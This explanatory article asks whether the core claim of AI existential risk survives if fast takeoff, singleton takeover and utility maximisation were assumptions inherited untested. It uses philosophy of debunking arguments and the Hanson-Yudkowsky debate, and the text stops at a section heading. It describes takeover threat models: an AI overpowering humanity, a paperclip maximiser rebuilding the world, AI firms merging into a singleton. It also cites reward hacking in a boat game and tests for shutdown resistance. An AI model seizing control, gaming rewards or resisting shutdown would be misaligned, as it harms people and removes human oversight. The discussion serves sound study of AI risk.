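# Inherited Scenario Assumptions and the Core Claim of AI Risk

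## The core claim and the three inherited assumptions

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems more capable than people cause human extinction or permanently end human control over the future. The best-known argument for this risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their scenario, one machine improves itself very fast, takes over the world and uses it to pursue a single goal. Critics reply that nobody established these details. They say the details are inherited assumptions, which a small community passed down and later believers accepted without testing them again.

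Many people believe the core claim, which is that there is a serious chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The claim does not specify how fast the AI develops, how many systems are involved or how they make decisions. It covers only permanent harm, so a disaster from which humanity recovers does not count, however many people die.

### Three strengths of the claim

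The weakest version of the core claim is the one just given, that there is a serious chance of catastrophe. Someone who holds it may think catastrophe is unlikely, but likely enough to justify a large effort to prevent it. In a stronger version, catastrophe is more likely than not, and in the strongest, it is nearly certain unless something drastic changes.

All three have defenders. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments for philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini found little consensus on the odds of an AI catastrophe. A small group, including Yudkowsky, thinks extinction is the default outcome of advanced AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10 per cent, and others doubt that the risk is that high. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as concluding that an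 existential catastrophe is likely.

An argument can refute a strong version of the claim without refuting a weaker one. Suppose someone puts the odds of extinction at 95 per cent, then learns that several of their reasons were bad and lowers the estimate to 20. They no longer think extinction is nearly certain, or even more likely than not, but a one-in-five chance is still serious. It also matters whether an estimate already allows for people trying to prevent the outcome. The conclusion that Thorstad (2024) draws from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's premises in *Against the singularity hypothesis* holds only "absent significant corrective measures". Someone could accept that conclusion and still expect things to go well, because they expect people to take such measures.

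### The classic scenario

A research project builds an AI about as capable as its own engineers. The AI starts improving itself, each version is better at this than the last, and within days it is far more capable than any human (fast takeoff). No rival has time to catch up. The AI outwits or overpowers everyone who might stop it and takes sole control of the world (singleton takeover). It has one fixed goal, which differs slightly from what its makers intended, and it rebuilds everything, including people, into whatever serves that goal best (utility maximiser).

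Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI, and a fast takeoff is a short one. Thorstad reports that Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it took months or years, and thought it highly likely that one or the other would happen. Other writers call a takeoff fast if it takes up to about a year. The usual proposed cause is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Some versions of the idea are much milder than Bostrom's. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to recent criticism by philosophers, considers the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

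Progress can be fast without discontinuity, which is a sudden jump in capability above the earlier trend. In a growth model of Bostrom's that Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. The curve becomes extremely steep, but it has no break. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a less extreme example. It describes AI progress so far as smooth, and argues that if the same exponential trend continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. Progress can also be discontinuous without being fast overall, since one insight could lift a system well above the trend and leave it stuck there for a decade.

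The distinction affects how much warning people get. If capability jumps, the first dangerous system may have no slightly weaker predecessor whose failures people could have learned from. Adamczewski argued that much of the case in *Superintelligence* depended on such a jump. With smooth progress there would be predecessors, but if progress is also very fast, each may be around for only a few weeks before the next arrives, leaving little time to learn from its failures.

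A singleton is a single decision-maker, human or AI, with no effective rival anywhere in the world. The step before it is usually a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to take control of the world. In the classic scenario, a fast takeoff provides that lead, because if the takeoff takes days, the first project to start finishes before anyone else has begun. But a fast takeoff need not produce a singleton, since a dozen companies that advanced quickly and at the same pace would produce a dozen powerful AIs. A singleton could also emerge slowly. The computer engineer Wei Dai sketched one way this could happen in a comment on *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In his scenario, AI-run firms merge because AIs do not have the coordination problems that people have, some countries allow the mergers for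 the competitive edge, and eventually one AI controls a whole economy and gains a decisive advantage over humanity.

A utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value on one fixed scale of preferences. The scale assigns each possible outcome *o* a number *U(o)*, its utility. To value an action *a*, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that *a* leads to it, and adds up the results:

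EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

It then takes the action with the largest total. Bostrom's paperclip story shows why this worried people. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay co-written by the legal scholar Peter Salib, retells the version in which a very powerful AI has to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI makes them, but it can never be quite sure of its count, so it converts the solar system into equipment for checking. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose exactly a million clips is worth 1 and any other result is worth 0. If the AI stops when it is 99.9 per cent sure that the count is right, the expected value is 0.999. If more machinery to recount and correct the pile would raise that to 99.99 per cent, the expected value is 0.9999, so the AI builds the machinery. It does so even where people live, because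 the value depends only on the number of paperclips.

The paperclip story also relies on two ideas that do not require a utility maximiser. One is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. This already happens on a small scale. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose designers wanted it to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for scoring points. It steered in circles, collecting points, and did not win the race. The other idea is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would all find power, resources and self-preservation useful. An AI that only wanted to prove theorems could still use money to hire assistants or pay for computers. Instrumental convergence presupposes that the AI has goals, as Bales and colleagues point out. But having goals is a weaker condition than maximising one fixed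 scale. Most people have goals, but few rank every possible state of the world and pursue only the top one.

### What it means to object to the origin of a belief

An origin-based objection, or debunking argument, is the claim that a belief is poorly supported because of how people came to hold it. Suppose each tenant of a rented flat tells the next that the boiler leaks if the dial goes past 3, so everyone leaves it at 3. One tenant traces the rule back to an earlier boiler that the landlord replaced years ago, and nobody has tried the current one at 4.

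This discovery undercuts the belief about the dial, meaning that it removes the support for the belief without giving any evidence that the boiler is sound at 4. If a plumber ran the boiler at 5 all afternoon and found it dry, that would rebut the belief by giving evidence that it is false. After the undercutting discovery alone, the tenant should view this boiler as it is reasonable to view any boiler of that age, perhaps still with some worry.

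Suppose the tenants also believed, more vaguely, that the boiler was dangerous. If the rule about the dial was their only reason, that belief has lost its support too. But if they had also noticed rust around the valve, they still have that reason, regardless of the rule's history.

### Four answers

The same question arises for AI: does the core claim lose all, part or none of its support if fast takeoff, singleton takeover and the utility maximiser were inherited and not established? People give four answers, which differ more over how the world works than over values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. On average, about 40 per cent of the basic disagreements between a pair of opposing conclusions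 were about causes, 26 per cent about forecasts and 11 per cent about values. One podcast's guests are an unusual sample, but takeoff speed and the odds of a lasting lead are the kinds of causes and forecasts they disagreed about.

On the first answer, the core claim falls with the assumptions. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, comes close to this position as Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it. He considers the catastrophic risks overstated and manageable because he expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, breakthroughs to spread too quickly through the industry for any single actor to keep a decisive advantage, and countermeasures to follow as they have for every earlier technology. This is an attempt at rebuttal, since it offers reasons to think that a sudden takeover will not happen, and its strength does not depend on where the assumptions came from. To count against the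 core claim, the argument also needs the premise that gradual and widely shared progress is safe. Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist whom the study pairs with LeCun, rejects that premise because nobody gets a second chance after extinction.

Thorstad goes less far. He argues that the hypothesis of explosive self-improvement lacks good support, and that anyone who argues for existential risk without it must also show that slower-growing AIs could still form a singleton, that AIs without near-magical powers could still destroy humanity or permanently curtail its potential, and that a more distant threat calls for action now. Thorstad weakens one argument for the core claim, so its defenders need a better one, but he does not say that the claim is false. Moreover, only defenders who think that catastrophe requires a singleton need to show that one could form.

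The second answer is that the core claim survives at a lower probability. Amodei rejects the view that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He says pessimists tacitly assume that an AI must pursue a single, coherent, narrow goal, whereas the models his company studies are psychologically far more complex. He still counts misalignment as a real risk, because these models also behave in strange ways that nobody planned, and some of those behaviours could be both persistent and destructive. Of the three assumptions, Amodei gives up only the one about a single goal. He expects very rapid progress, and he thinks that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a model smarter than Nobel Prize winners, would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to.

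Christiano's post drops a different part of the scenario, in which an AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. It describes a world that hands more and more decisions to AI systems until people can no longer take them back. He wanted readers to separate objections to there being any risk from objections to factors that make it worse, such as fast takeoff. If fast takeoff makes the risk worse, removing it should lower the odds of catastrophe somewhat, though the underlying problem remains. In the comments, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so at that time he held the core claim in its weakest form.

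Others build a case that does not depend on the assumptions. Carlsmith did much of this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which puts less weight than some earlier work on extremely rapid escalation, recursive self-improvement and one actor dominating the world. Bales and colleagues list routes to power that fit such a case: large numbers of merely capable AIs might act together, or people might hand over control because the systems are useful, as an army might with its drones. A case of this kind still needs AI systems that pursue goals, so it keeps a weaker version of the third assumption. In an AI Frontiers essay, Salib instead replaces the old support with new reasons. Salib grants that language models do not look like maximisers of any kind, but argues that newer training methods may pull them away from human-like aims, and that even human-like AIs would compete with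 people for scarce resources. These reasons may be good, but they cannot show that people who believed the core claim in 2014 had good reasons then.

The fourth answer is that the assumptions were right all along. It is hard to find a recent writer who fully defends all three together, but Daniel Kokotajlo comes close. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) describes his *AI 2027* as a narrative forecast of the next few years that ends with superhuman agents capable of wresting control from humanity, and judges his 2021 forecast of the world in 2026 frighteningly accurate. That record is a reason to listen to him about the pace of AI, but it is weaker evidence about whether one agent would end up in charge or whether it would maximise anything.

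Wei Dai defended the old picture more directly but more mildly. In reply to Christiano, Dai called the stereotyped image of catastrophe "still quite plausible", for example if there is already a lot of spare computing hardware when researchers find the last missing piece of general AI. That judgment would not justify near-certainty, but it could be enough to support the weakest form of the core claim, because a scenario that would probably end in extinction can add serious risk without being probable itself.

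## When the origin of a belief counts against it, and against which part

Critics who call fast takeoff, singleton takeover and the utility maximiser inherited assumptions are making a claim about why people hold them. Philosophers have long argued about when such a claim should make someone give up a belief, mostly using examples from religion, politics and ethics. Some have also tried to discredit one part of a view and keep the rest. Anyone who drops the inherited assumptions but still believes the core claim about AI is trying to do the same.

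### Two premises and a conclusion

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, set out the pattern that debunking arguments share:

- Causal premise: some influence X explains why a person believes that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth about p.
- Conclusion: the person is not justified in believing that p.

A coin toss is the simplest off-track influence. If someone tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that a bridge is safe, the result has no connection with the bridge. Most real cases involve bias rather than chance. Kahane's example is a doting mother who thinks that whatever her son does is admirable. She would think the same if he had done the opposite, so her opinion doesn't indicate whether he behaved well. This conclusion is only about her justification, so he may still have behaved well.

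The standard reply is that such arguments commit the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin and ignoring the reasons for it. Kahane discusses a speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if that is true, a critic of Marx still has to find a flaw in the reasons Marx gave.

Kahane accepts this as a general rule for assessing a claim someone has made. But he argues that a cause can still destroy a person's justification for a belief if nothing that tracks the truth also contributed to it. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity. This doesn't undermine his belief, because evidence and calculation also played a part. Similarly, the debunking argument fails if the disease only drew Marx's attention to something he had independent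 reason to believe, or if he later found good reasons that sustained the belief.

Sometimes what causes a belief also justifies it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because one remembers that his name is Owen.

A critic of the classic AI scenario has to show that a person's belief in fast takeoff still depends on trust in the group, and that the person has not since found reasons that would persuade an outsider. Showing that the person first met the idea in a particular book or on a particular website is not enough. Plenty of people first heard of evolution from a teacher they wanted to please, and that alone does not discredit their belief in it.

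### Oxford, Harvard and the chance of error

In 1961 the political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. An analytic truth, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true because of what its words mean, and a synthetic truth also depends on how the world is. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and that this was no reason to think it sound.

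Cohen (2000), in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, turned the worry into a general argument. It is irrational to prefer one belief to a rival without good reason. People lack good reason if they cannot justifiably think that their grounds are better than those of people who hold the rival belief. Many people who believe what they grew up with can see that their grounds are no better, and that they hold their belief rather than the rival only because of their upbringing. On this argument, their beliefs are irrational. Cohen found the steps hard to fault and the conclusion hard to accept, and he was not sure the argument was sound. He exempted anyone who can point to better grounds. Someone whose parents taught them that the earth is round might have believed it flat if raised in another home, but need not worry, because the evidence that it is round is overwhelming.

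Cohen also considered the excuse that insiders often hear a deeper and more careful case for their view than outsiders do, so they can fairly dismiss much criticism as shallow. He had done this himself as a young Marxist. But the excuse works only if the other side has no equally deep case for its own view, and insiders are badly placed to know whether it does.

According to Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), White thought that worries about a belief's origin get their force from disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry because able philosophers who knew the same arguments reached the opposite conclusion, and learning how he came to his own view gives him no further reason to worry. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. If Vavova is right, agreement within a group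 does not protect its beliefs from an objection based on their origin, since a shared bias would also produce agreement.

Vavova's own account starts from an imaginary experiment. A woman watches a video and then reads some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. She finds the data overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that half the participants saw subliminal cues that pushed them towards one reading of the data, and that they cannot tell her which half she was in. She cannot answer, "Pet therapy works, and I believe it works, so luckily I saw no cues," because that answer relies on the belief in doubt. Someone may have secretly influenced the experimenters too, but they have no evidence of it, whereas she has learned that there is a 50 per cent chance she saw the cues.

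Vavova concludes from the case that people should revise their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it. Being mistaken includes being biased or overconfident, as well as believing something false.

What this implies for Cohen depends on what he knew about the two universities. He thought them equally good at training philosophers. Since their students came away with opposite views, at least one university was leading its students to a false view, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. So he should have become less confident. Vavova then supposes that Cohen had known that W. V. Quine at Harvard was very charismatic and A. J. Ayer at Oxford was dull. He could then have suspected that the Harvard students were following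 their teacher, and he might reasonably have kept his view.

A stricter rule would require people to revise every belief unless they can show, on independent grounds, that they are reliable. White was suspicious of this rule because it leads to general scepticism, since nobody can check all of their own thinking without relying on some of it. Vavova's principle avoids the problem because it applies only where there is positive evidence of error. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes intermediate "gray cases", where learning about an influence gives a person reason to investigate further but not to give up the belief.

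By Vavova's standard, people who picked up a belief about AI from friends don't have to abandon it for that reason alone, but they do have to revise it if there is independent evidence that the friends were unreliable on such matters, for example because the group rewarded agreement. They cannot dismiss that evidence by arguing that the group was right about AI.

### What is left after undercutting

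The tenant who learns that the rule about the boiler dial is out of date still has to consider the boiler's age and the rust around its valve. Undercutting returns confidence to the level that such independent evidence supports, which can be high or low, and even higher than before. Vavova notes that the direction of the revision depends on how the influence worked. For example, a weather app that has frozen on "light showers" may have kept its owner from expecting a storm.

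Someone who stops trusting the classic scenario should likewise ask what else they know about AI. The program that steered its boat in circles to collect points is still evidence about misalignment, and so is the record of dangerous technologies that people learned to control as evidence against serious risk. How far their estimate of the risk should move depends on how much of it rested on each assumption, which can partly be calculated. But someone who concludes "there is no serious risk" from "those assumptions were never tested" has mistaken undercutting, which removes support for a claim, for rebuttal, which gives evidence against it.

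### How a detail can relate to a core

Cohen imagines identical twins separated at birth. They meet at 20, when one is a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. Each realizes that if she had been raised in her sister's home, she would almost certainly have her sister's beliefs. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for them to keep their denominational beliefs, but it need not make them doubt the Christianity they share. Their Christianity comes into question when they meet a third sister, who is Jewish, and their belief in God only when they meet a fourth, who is an atheist. The difference between a Presbyterian and a Catholic home can explain why the twins disagree about the Pope, but not why both believe in God.

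Beliefs about AI also combine a core claim, that there is a serious chance of catastrophe, with a detailed story, in which a single machine that maximises one goal suddenly takes over. The core claim cannot be less probable than the story, because every version of the story that ends in extinction is also a catastrophe. But how much support the core claim keeps when the story loses its support depends on how the two are connected in a person's thinking. A parked car can illustrate four possible connections.

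A neighbour tells Ana that a blue van hit her car in the night, and she has only his word for it. If she learns that he is colour-blind, she loses her reason to think the van was blue but not her reason to think something hit the car. If he turns out to have been abroad that night, she loses both. When a detail and a core claim rest on the same testimony, the effect on the core claim depends on why the testimony about the detail was unreliable. The same applies to a reader who took both fast takeoff and the danger of AI on trust from Bostrom. If Bostrom misjudged takeoff because nobody in 2014 had seen a modern language model, the error may be confined to takeoff. If he and his readers were too willing to believe dramatic stories in general, the reader also has less reason to believe that AI is dangerous.

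Now suppose that the neighbour saw nothing. Ana finds a streak of blue paint on the car door and infers that another vehicle hit it. Then her son admits that he leaned a freshly painted bicycle there. Ana inferred the core from the detail, so she no longer has a reason to think a collision more likely for her car than for any other on the street. In Adamczewski's reading, much of the argument in *Superintelligence* depended in this way on a sudden jump. Anyone who expected catastrophe only because they expected the jump loses their reason for it once they stop believing in the jump.

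A detail may also merely illustrate the core claim. Ana's friend warns her that cars parked on the bend get hit because the road is narrow and people drive fast, and adds that some delivery van will take her mirror off. Ana then learns that delivery vans cannot fit under the bridge at the end of the street. This rules out one kind of accident but weakens the warning only slightly, though the image of the van may have worried her more than the narrow road alone would have. The paperclip story is such an illustration for people whose actual reasons are misalignment and instrumental convergence. But the label "illustration" is easy to abuse. If every example of how AI could cause a catastrophe fails and nobody can supply another, then the examples were part of the argument.

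In the last version, Ana has the neighbour's word, but she has also seen a fresh dent and broken glass on the road. When she learns that he was abroad, she still has good reason to believe the core claim, that there was a collision, because the dent and glass support it separately. Carlsmith's case for AI risk, which puts less weight on rapid escalation and a single dominant AI, is an attempt to provide such support, but it helps only if it is separate. If Ana had only heard about the glass from a friend, who had heard about it from the neighbour, the friend's report would add nothing to the neighbour's word.

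Believers may also have looked for new support because they wanted to keep the belief. Kahane distinguishes post hoc justification, where someone looks for good reasons and finds them, from post hoc rationalisation, where the same bias also shapes the reasons they produce. A biased search can still turn up a good argument, and we can check whether it did by examining the argument. This is harder when the argument rests on a bare judgment, such as a feeling that some step is 40 per cent likely, because there is little else to examine. It then matters again what may have biased the person's judgment.

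People seldom give separate arguments for the same conclusion in conversation. Of the 1,943 conclusions that Koçak and colleagues extracted from the Lex Fridman podcast, only 118 (6.1 per cent) drew on more than one chain of reasoning. Podcast guests do not list every reason they have, but a listener who adopts a belief about AI from such a conversation will often learn only one argument for it, and will have no other support for the belief if that argument fails.

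### Singer and Greene on moral intuitions

The best-known attempt at partial debunking in ethics concerns runaway trolleys. Many people think it is permissible to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push one person onto the track to save five. Kahane reports that the philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene explains this difference by evolution. On Greene's account, our ancestors lived with close-up violence for a very long time and evolved a strong revulsion to it, whereas ways of killing at a distance are recent. The philosopher Peter Singer adds that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. They conclude that such intuitions do not support deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best results. Singer thinks this argument does not undermine utilitarianism, the view that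 people should do whatever produces the most well-being for everyone. He argues that utilitarianism rests on a rational intuition, and that evolution would not have favoured equal concern for all.

Kahane objects that the same method undermines what Singer wants to keep. Evolution explains why people care about their relatives and neighbours, and utilitarians extend that concern to everyone. Kahane compares this to a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his own backyard. A critic tells him that his backyard is nothing special, so he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no better. Kahane adds that utilitarians need the belief that pleasure is good and pain is bad, which is one of the easiest beliefs to explain by evolution. He concludes that if evolutionary debunking works at all, it discredits far more than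 its users intend.

The philosopher Regina Rini raised a different problem in *Debunking Debunking* (2016). To discredit a moral intuition, the debunker has to judge that the process behind it responds to something morally irrelevant, such as physical closeness. That is itself a moral judgment with its own psychological origin. The debunker must then show that this origin is sound, which takes another moral judgment, and so on. Rini argued that debunkers have no principled place to stop, so they never establish their conclusion.

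Kahane's objection applies quite directly to AI. If deference within a small community explains why people believe in fast takeoff, it may also explain why they believe in instrumental convergence, or why they find high estimates of risk normal. Defenders of the core claim cannot simply assume that deference shaped only the beliefs they no longer need. But they have a way out of Rini's regress that moral philosophers lack, because researchers can test whether AI systems resist being shut down or seek more access than a task requires. A result that sceptics can reproduce does not depend on anyone's upbringing, though people may still disagree about what it implies for more capable systems.

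### Fresnel's equations without the ether

Philosophers of science have the same problem with successful theories that turned out to be partly false. In the 1820s the French physicist Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects at different angles. For light that hits the surface head-on, the reflected share is

R = ((n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂))²

where n₁ and n₂ are the refractive indices of the two materials, which measure how much each one slows light. With air at 1 and glass at 1.5, R is 0.04, so the glass reflects about 4 per cent. Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in the ether, an elastic medium that fills all of space. Physicists have since given up the ether, but they still use his equations, which follow from James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism.

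Philip Kitcher, in *The Advancement of Science* (1993), and Stathis Psillos, in *Scientific Realism* (1999), argued that it is reasonable to keep the parts of a failed theory that produced its successes. Kitcher separated "working posits", which scientists used to derive their successful predictions, from things they merely thought had to exist for the theory to be true. Psillos proposed that part of a theory deserves credit for a prediction only if scientists could neither derive the prediction without it nor replace it with another reasonable assumption. By this test, Fresnel's equations deserve credit but the ether does not.

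Kyle Stanford objected in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that philosophers identify the working parts of a theory with hindsight. They know which parts later physicists kept, and they find that those were the ones that mattered. Maxwell was sure that light needed a medium to travel through. If he could not tell that the ether was dispensable, scientists today may be no better at telling which parts of their own theories are. Stanford wanted a criterion that picks out the trustworthy parts before the theory fails. Scientists could apply Psillos's test that early, since anyone can check a derivation at any time, but a physicist who cannot imagine waves without a medium will not try the derivation without one.

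Stanford's objection applies to anyone who held that advanced AI would be a utility maximiser, saw language models turn out differently, and then said the maximiser had never been essential. Fresnel's equations make correct predictions that anyone can check with a pane of glass, but the core claim about AI has no comparable record because it concerns an event that has not happened. Its defenders can show that the parts they keep support the conclusion, but they cannot point to past success as a reason to trust those parts.

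### Telling a principled cut from a convenient one

Together, the debates in ethics and in the philosophy of science suggest some questions to ask of anyone who gives up a detail and keeps the core:

- Does the influence that discredits the detail also explain why people believe the part they are keeping?
- Does the argument for the core still work when someone writes it out without the detail? An argument can drop the words "fast takeoff" and still assume that nobody will have time to correct a mistake.
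- Did anyone say which parts were essential before the detail came under attack?

Christiano does fairly well on timing. In 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, he was already asking people to separate objections to fast takeoff from objections to there being any risk at all, although others had by then been criticising fast takeoff for years. The early date weakens the suspicion that he dropped the sudden takeover only because language models had made it look dated. It does not make his argument correct, and an argument made late can still be good. Timing matters most when people cannot easily check an argument directly. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos studied the further problem of whether repeated changes of this kind amount to progress or evasion.

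### Disbelief has causes too

Kahane points out that the beliefs on both sides of a dispute can have debunking explanations. Anyone who uses such an explanation against an opponent should at least rule out that a similar influence shaped their own view.

Commercial interest is an obvious example of an origin that may count against a belief. Companies that sell AI may gain if customers and regulators think it is safe. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, mention Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, who was sceptical of speculative predictions about AI and wanted attention to go to current problems. But critics also accuse people who warn of extinction of acting from self-interest. They argue that such warnings make the technology look powerful, attract investment and draw attention away from the harm AI companies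 already do.

Swoboda and colleagues found little support for this last charge. They found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise in generative AI investment, which grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT led to both the investment and the worry. They also note that academics, philanthropists and others with no obvious stake in AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's public statement on extinction risk. Geoffrey Hinton left Google mainly so that he could criticise the industry freely. Even if the warnings did benefit companies, that would be an effect of the belief, whereas a debunking argument has to be about what caused it.

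Sceptics deserve the same treatment. Where Clegg works does not explain why Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of AI companies, also rejects the focus on extinction, or why the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that a superintelligent system would care about human values. Mitchell's claim is a reason, and people have to answer it on its merits. Commercial interest does not predict which side someone will take, since Amodei runs an AI company and warns that its products could be catastrophic.

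A more widespread cause of disbelief is the habit of expecting things to go on as normal. The habit is usually a good one. People who assume that the bank will open tomorrow are nearly always right, and they learned to assume it from banks that opened. The habit is less reliable about extinction, because nobody can have learned from living through an earlier human extinction. People would have the same unbroken record of survival whether they had been safe or lucky. The record is still worth something, because a technology that could kill everyone might well cause smaller disasters first, and people could learn from those. But this argument holds only if the smaller disasters come early enough to act on, which believers in fast takeoff deny.

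## The texts and the community from which the assumptions came

The founding texts contain reasons for all three assumptions, though critics who say that later believers inherited the assumptions often add that the earlier writers never gave good reasons for them. Some of the reasons are analogies, and others are models borrowed from economics and computer science. By 2008, at least one prominent economist was publicly disputing the case for fast takeoff.

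### Fast takeoff, from Good to Yudkowsky

The statistician I. J. Good published the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

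This argument explains why improvement might continue without people, but it doesn't establish how fast. The first ultraintelligent machine might take ten years to design its successor, and the successor might take twenty to design the next because the easy improvements had already been made. Good called his paper speculation, and there is nothing wrong with speculating. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) quotes Alan Turing's argument that conjectures suggest useful research and do no harm as long as everyone can tell them from proved facts. The charge against later believers is that they stopped distinguishing conjecture from fact.

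Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave a reason to expect rapid change. Natural selection tests an idea by letting animals live or die, whereas people can imagine the result beforehand and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would outpace people as people outpace evolution, and would build still more intelligent machines on a still shorter time scale. The most dramatic part of the idea, that everything might be over in days, had the least support. Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies" for what would happen a month or a day after the breakthrough, and he pointed to the novelist Greg Bear for a picture of major changes within hours.

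Vinge made the idea partly testable. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how the idea could fail. Hardware progress would level off because nobody could automate the design of ever more complex machines, and the runaway would never start. His scenario was broader than the one that later became standard. Networks might "wake up", biologists might improve the human brain, or people might merge so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhuman. He thought this last route was probably easier than AI alone.

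Anyone who inherited the idea of runaway progress needed a separate reason to expect a catastrophe. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible results, but Burden notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted a singularity in 2045, was far more optimistic about people's ability to control it.

One of these assumptions came from Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which at first set out to build advanced AI and make it safe. He wanted to write a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own code. In what he called the default scenario, the first AI to pass human level by modifying itself would have almost absolute physical power over the world because it could improve so quickly, and its values would then determine what happened to everyone else.

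### The debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky defended this picture against the economist Robin Hanson on a blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges ("foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly).

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the main improvements to itself, and continue until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, email, hypertext and video conferencing. His team had a long head start and exceptionally good ideas, but it lost most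 of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without displacing anyone. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

Yudkowsky thought the right precedent was human brains, not Engelbart. He believed humans took over from other animals because each gain fed quickly into the next, which did not happen to Engelbart's team. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools. Much of their disagreement was about which past event an AI takeoff would resemble, and there are very few past events of either kind. Hanson counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

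Ben Garfinkel, who had worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom founded, later picked out the main reasons Yudkowsky gave. According to Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, there were four:

- A person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte.
- The brain does not look very complicated next to something like a computer operating system.
- Humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees, apparently thanks to a small improvement in the brain's architecture.
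- Natural selection is a simple process, and it still produced the human mind.

Most of these assumptions come from the 2011 debate, where Yudkowsky described his scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement". In it, a few programmers have a deep insight, write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, and set off an intelligence explosion. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump in their 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week.

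Of the four reasons, the one about chimpanzees is a fairly good reason to think that a modest change in design can make an enormous difference to ability. But human ancestors took hundreds of thousands of years to turn their better brains into control of the planet, so it gives little support to a timetable of a week. Garfinkel thought the justifications were much too weak for such an extreme prediction. He also thought the scenario owed a lot to how people built AI at the time, which was by writing code. A programmer who expects progress to come from clever code will not expect to need much computing power or data. Hanson argued at the time that Yudkowsky underrated both, although Hanson did not foresee today's neural networks either.

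If Garfinkel is right about this influence, it explains the assumption of a small team in a basement better than it explains the general idea of AI speeding up AI research. A company with a vast data centre could also use its AI to build a better AI.

### The singleton

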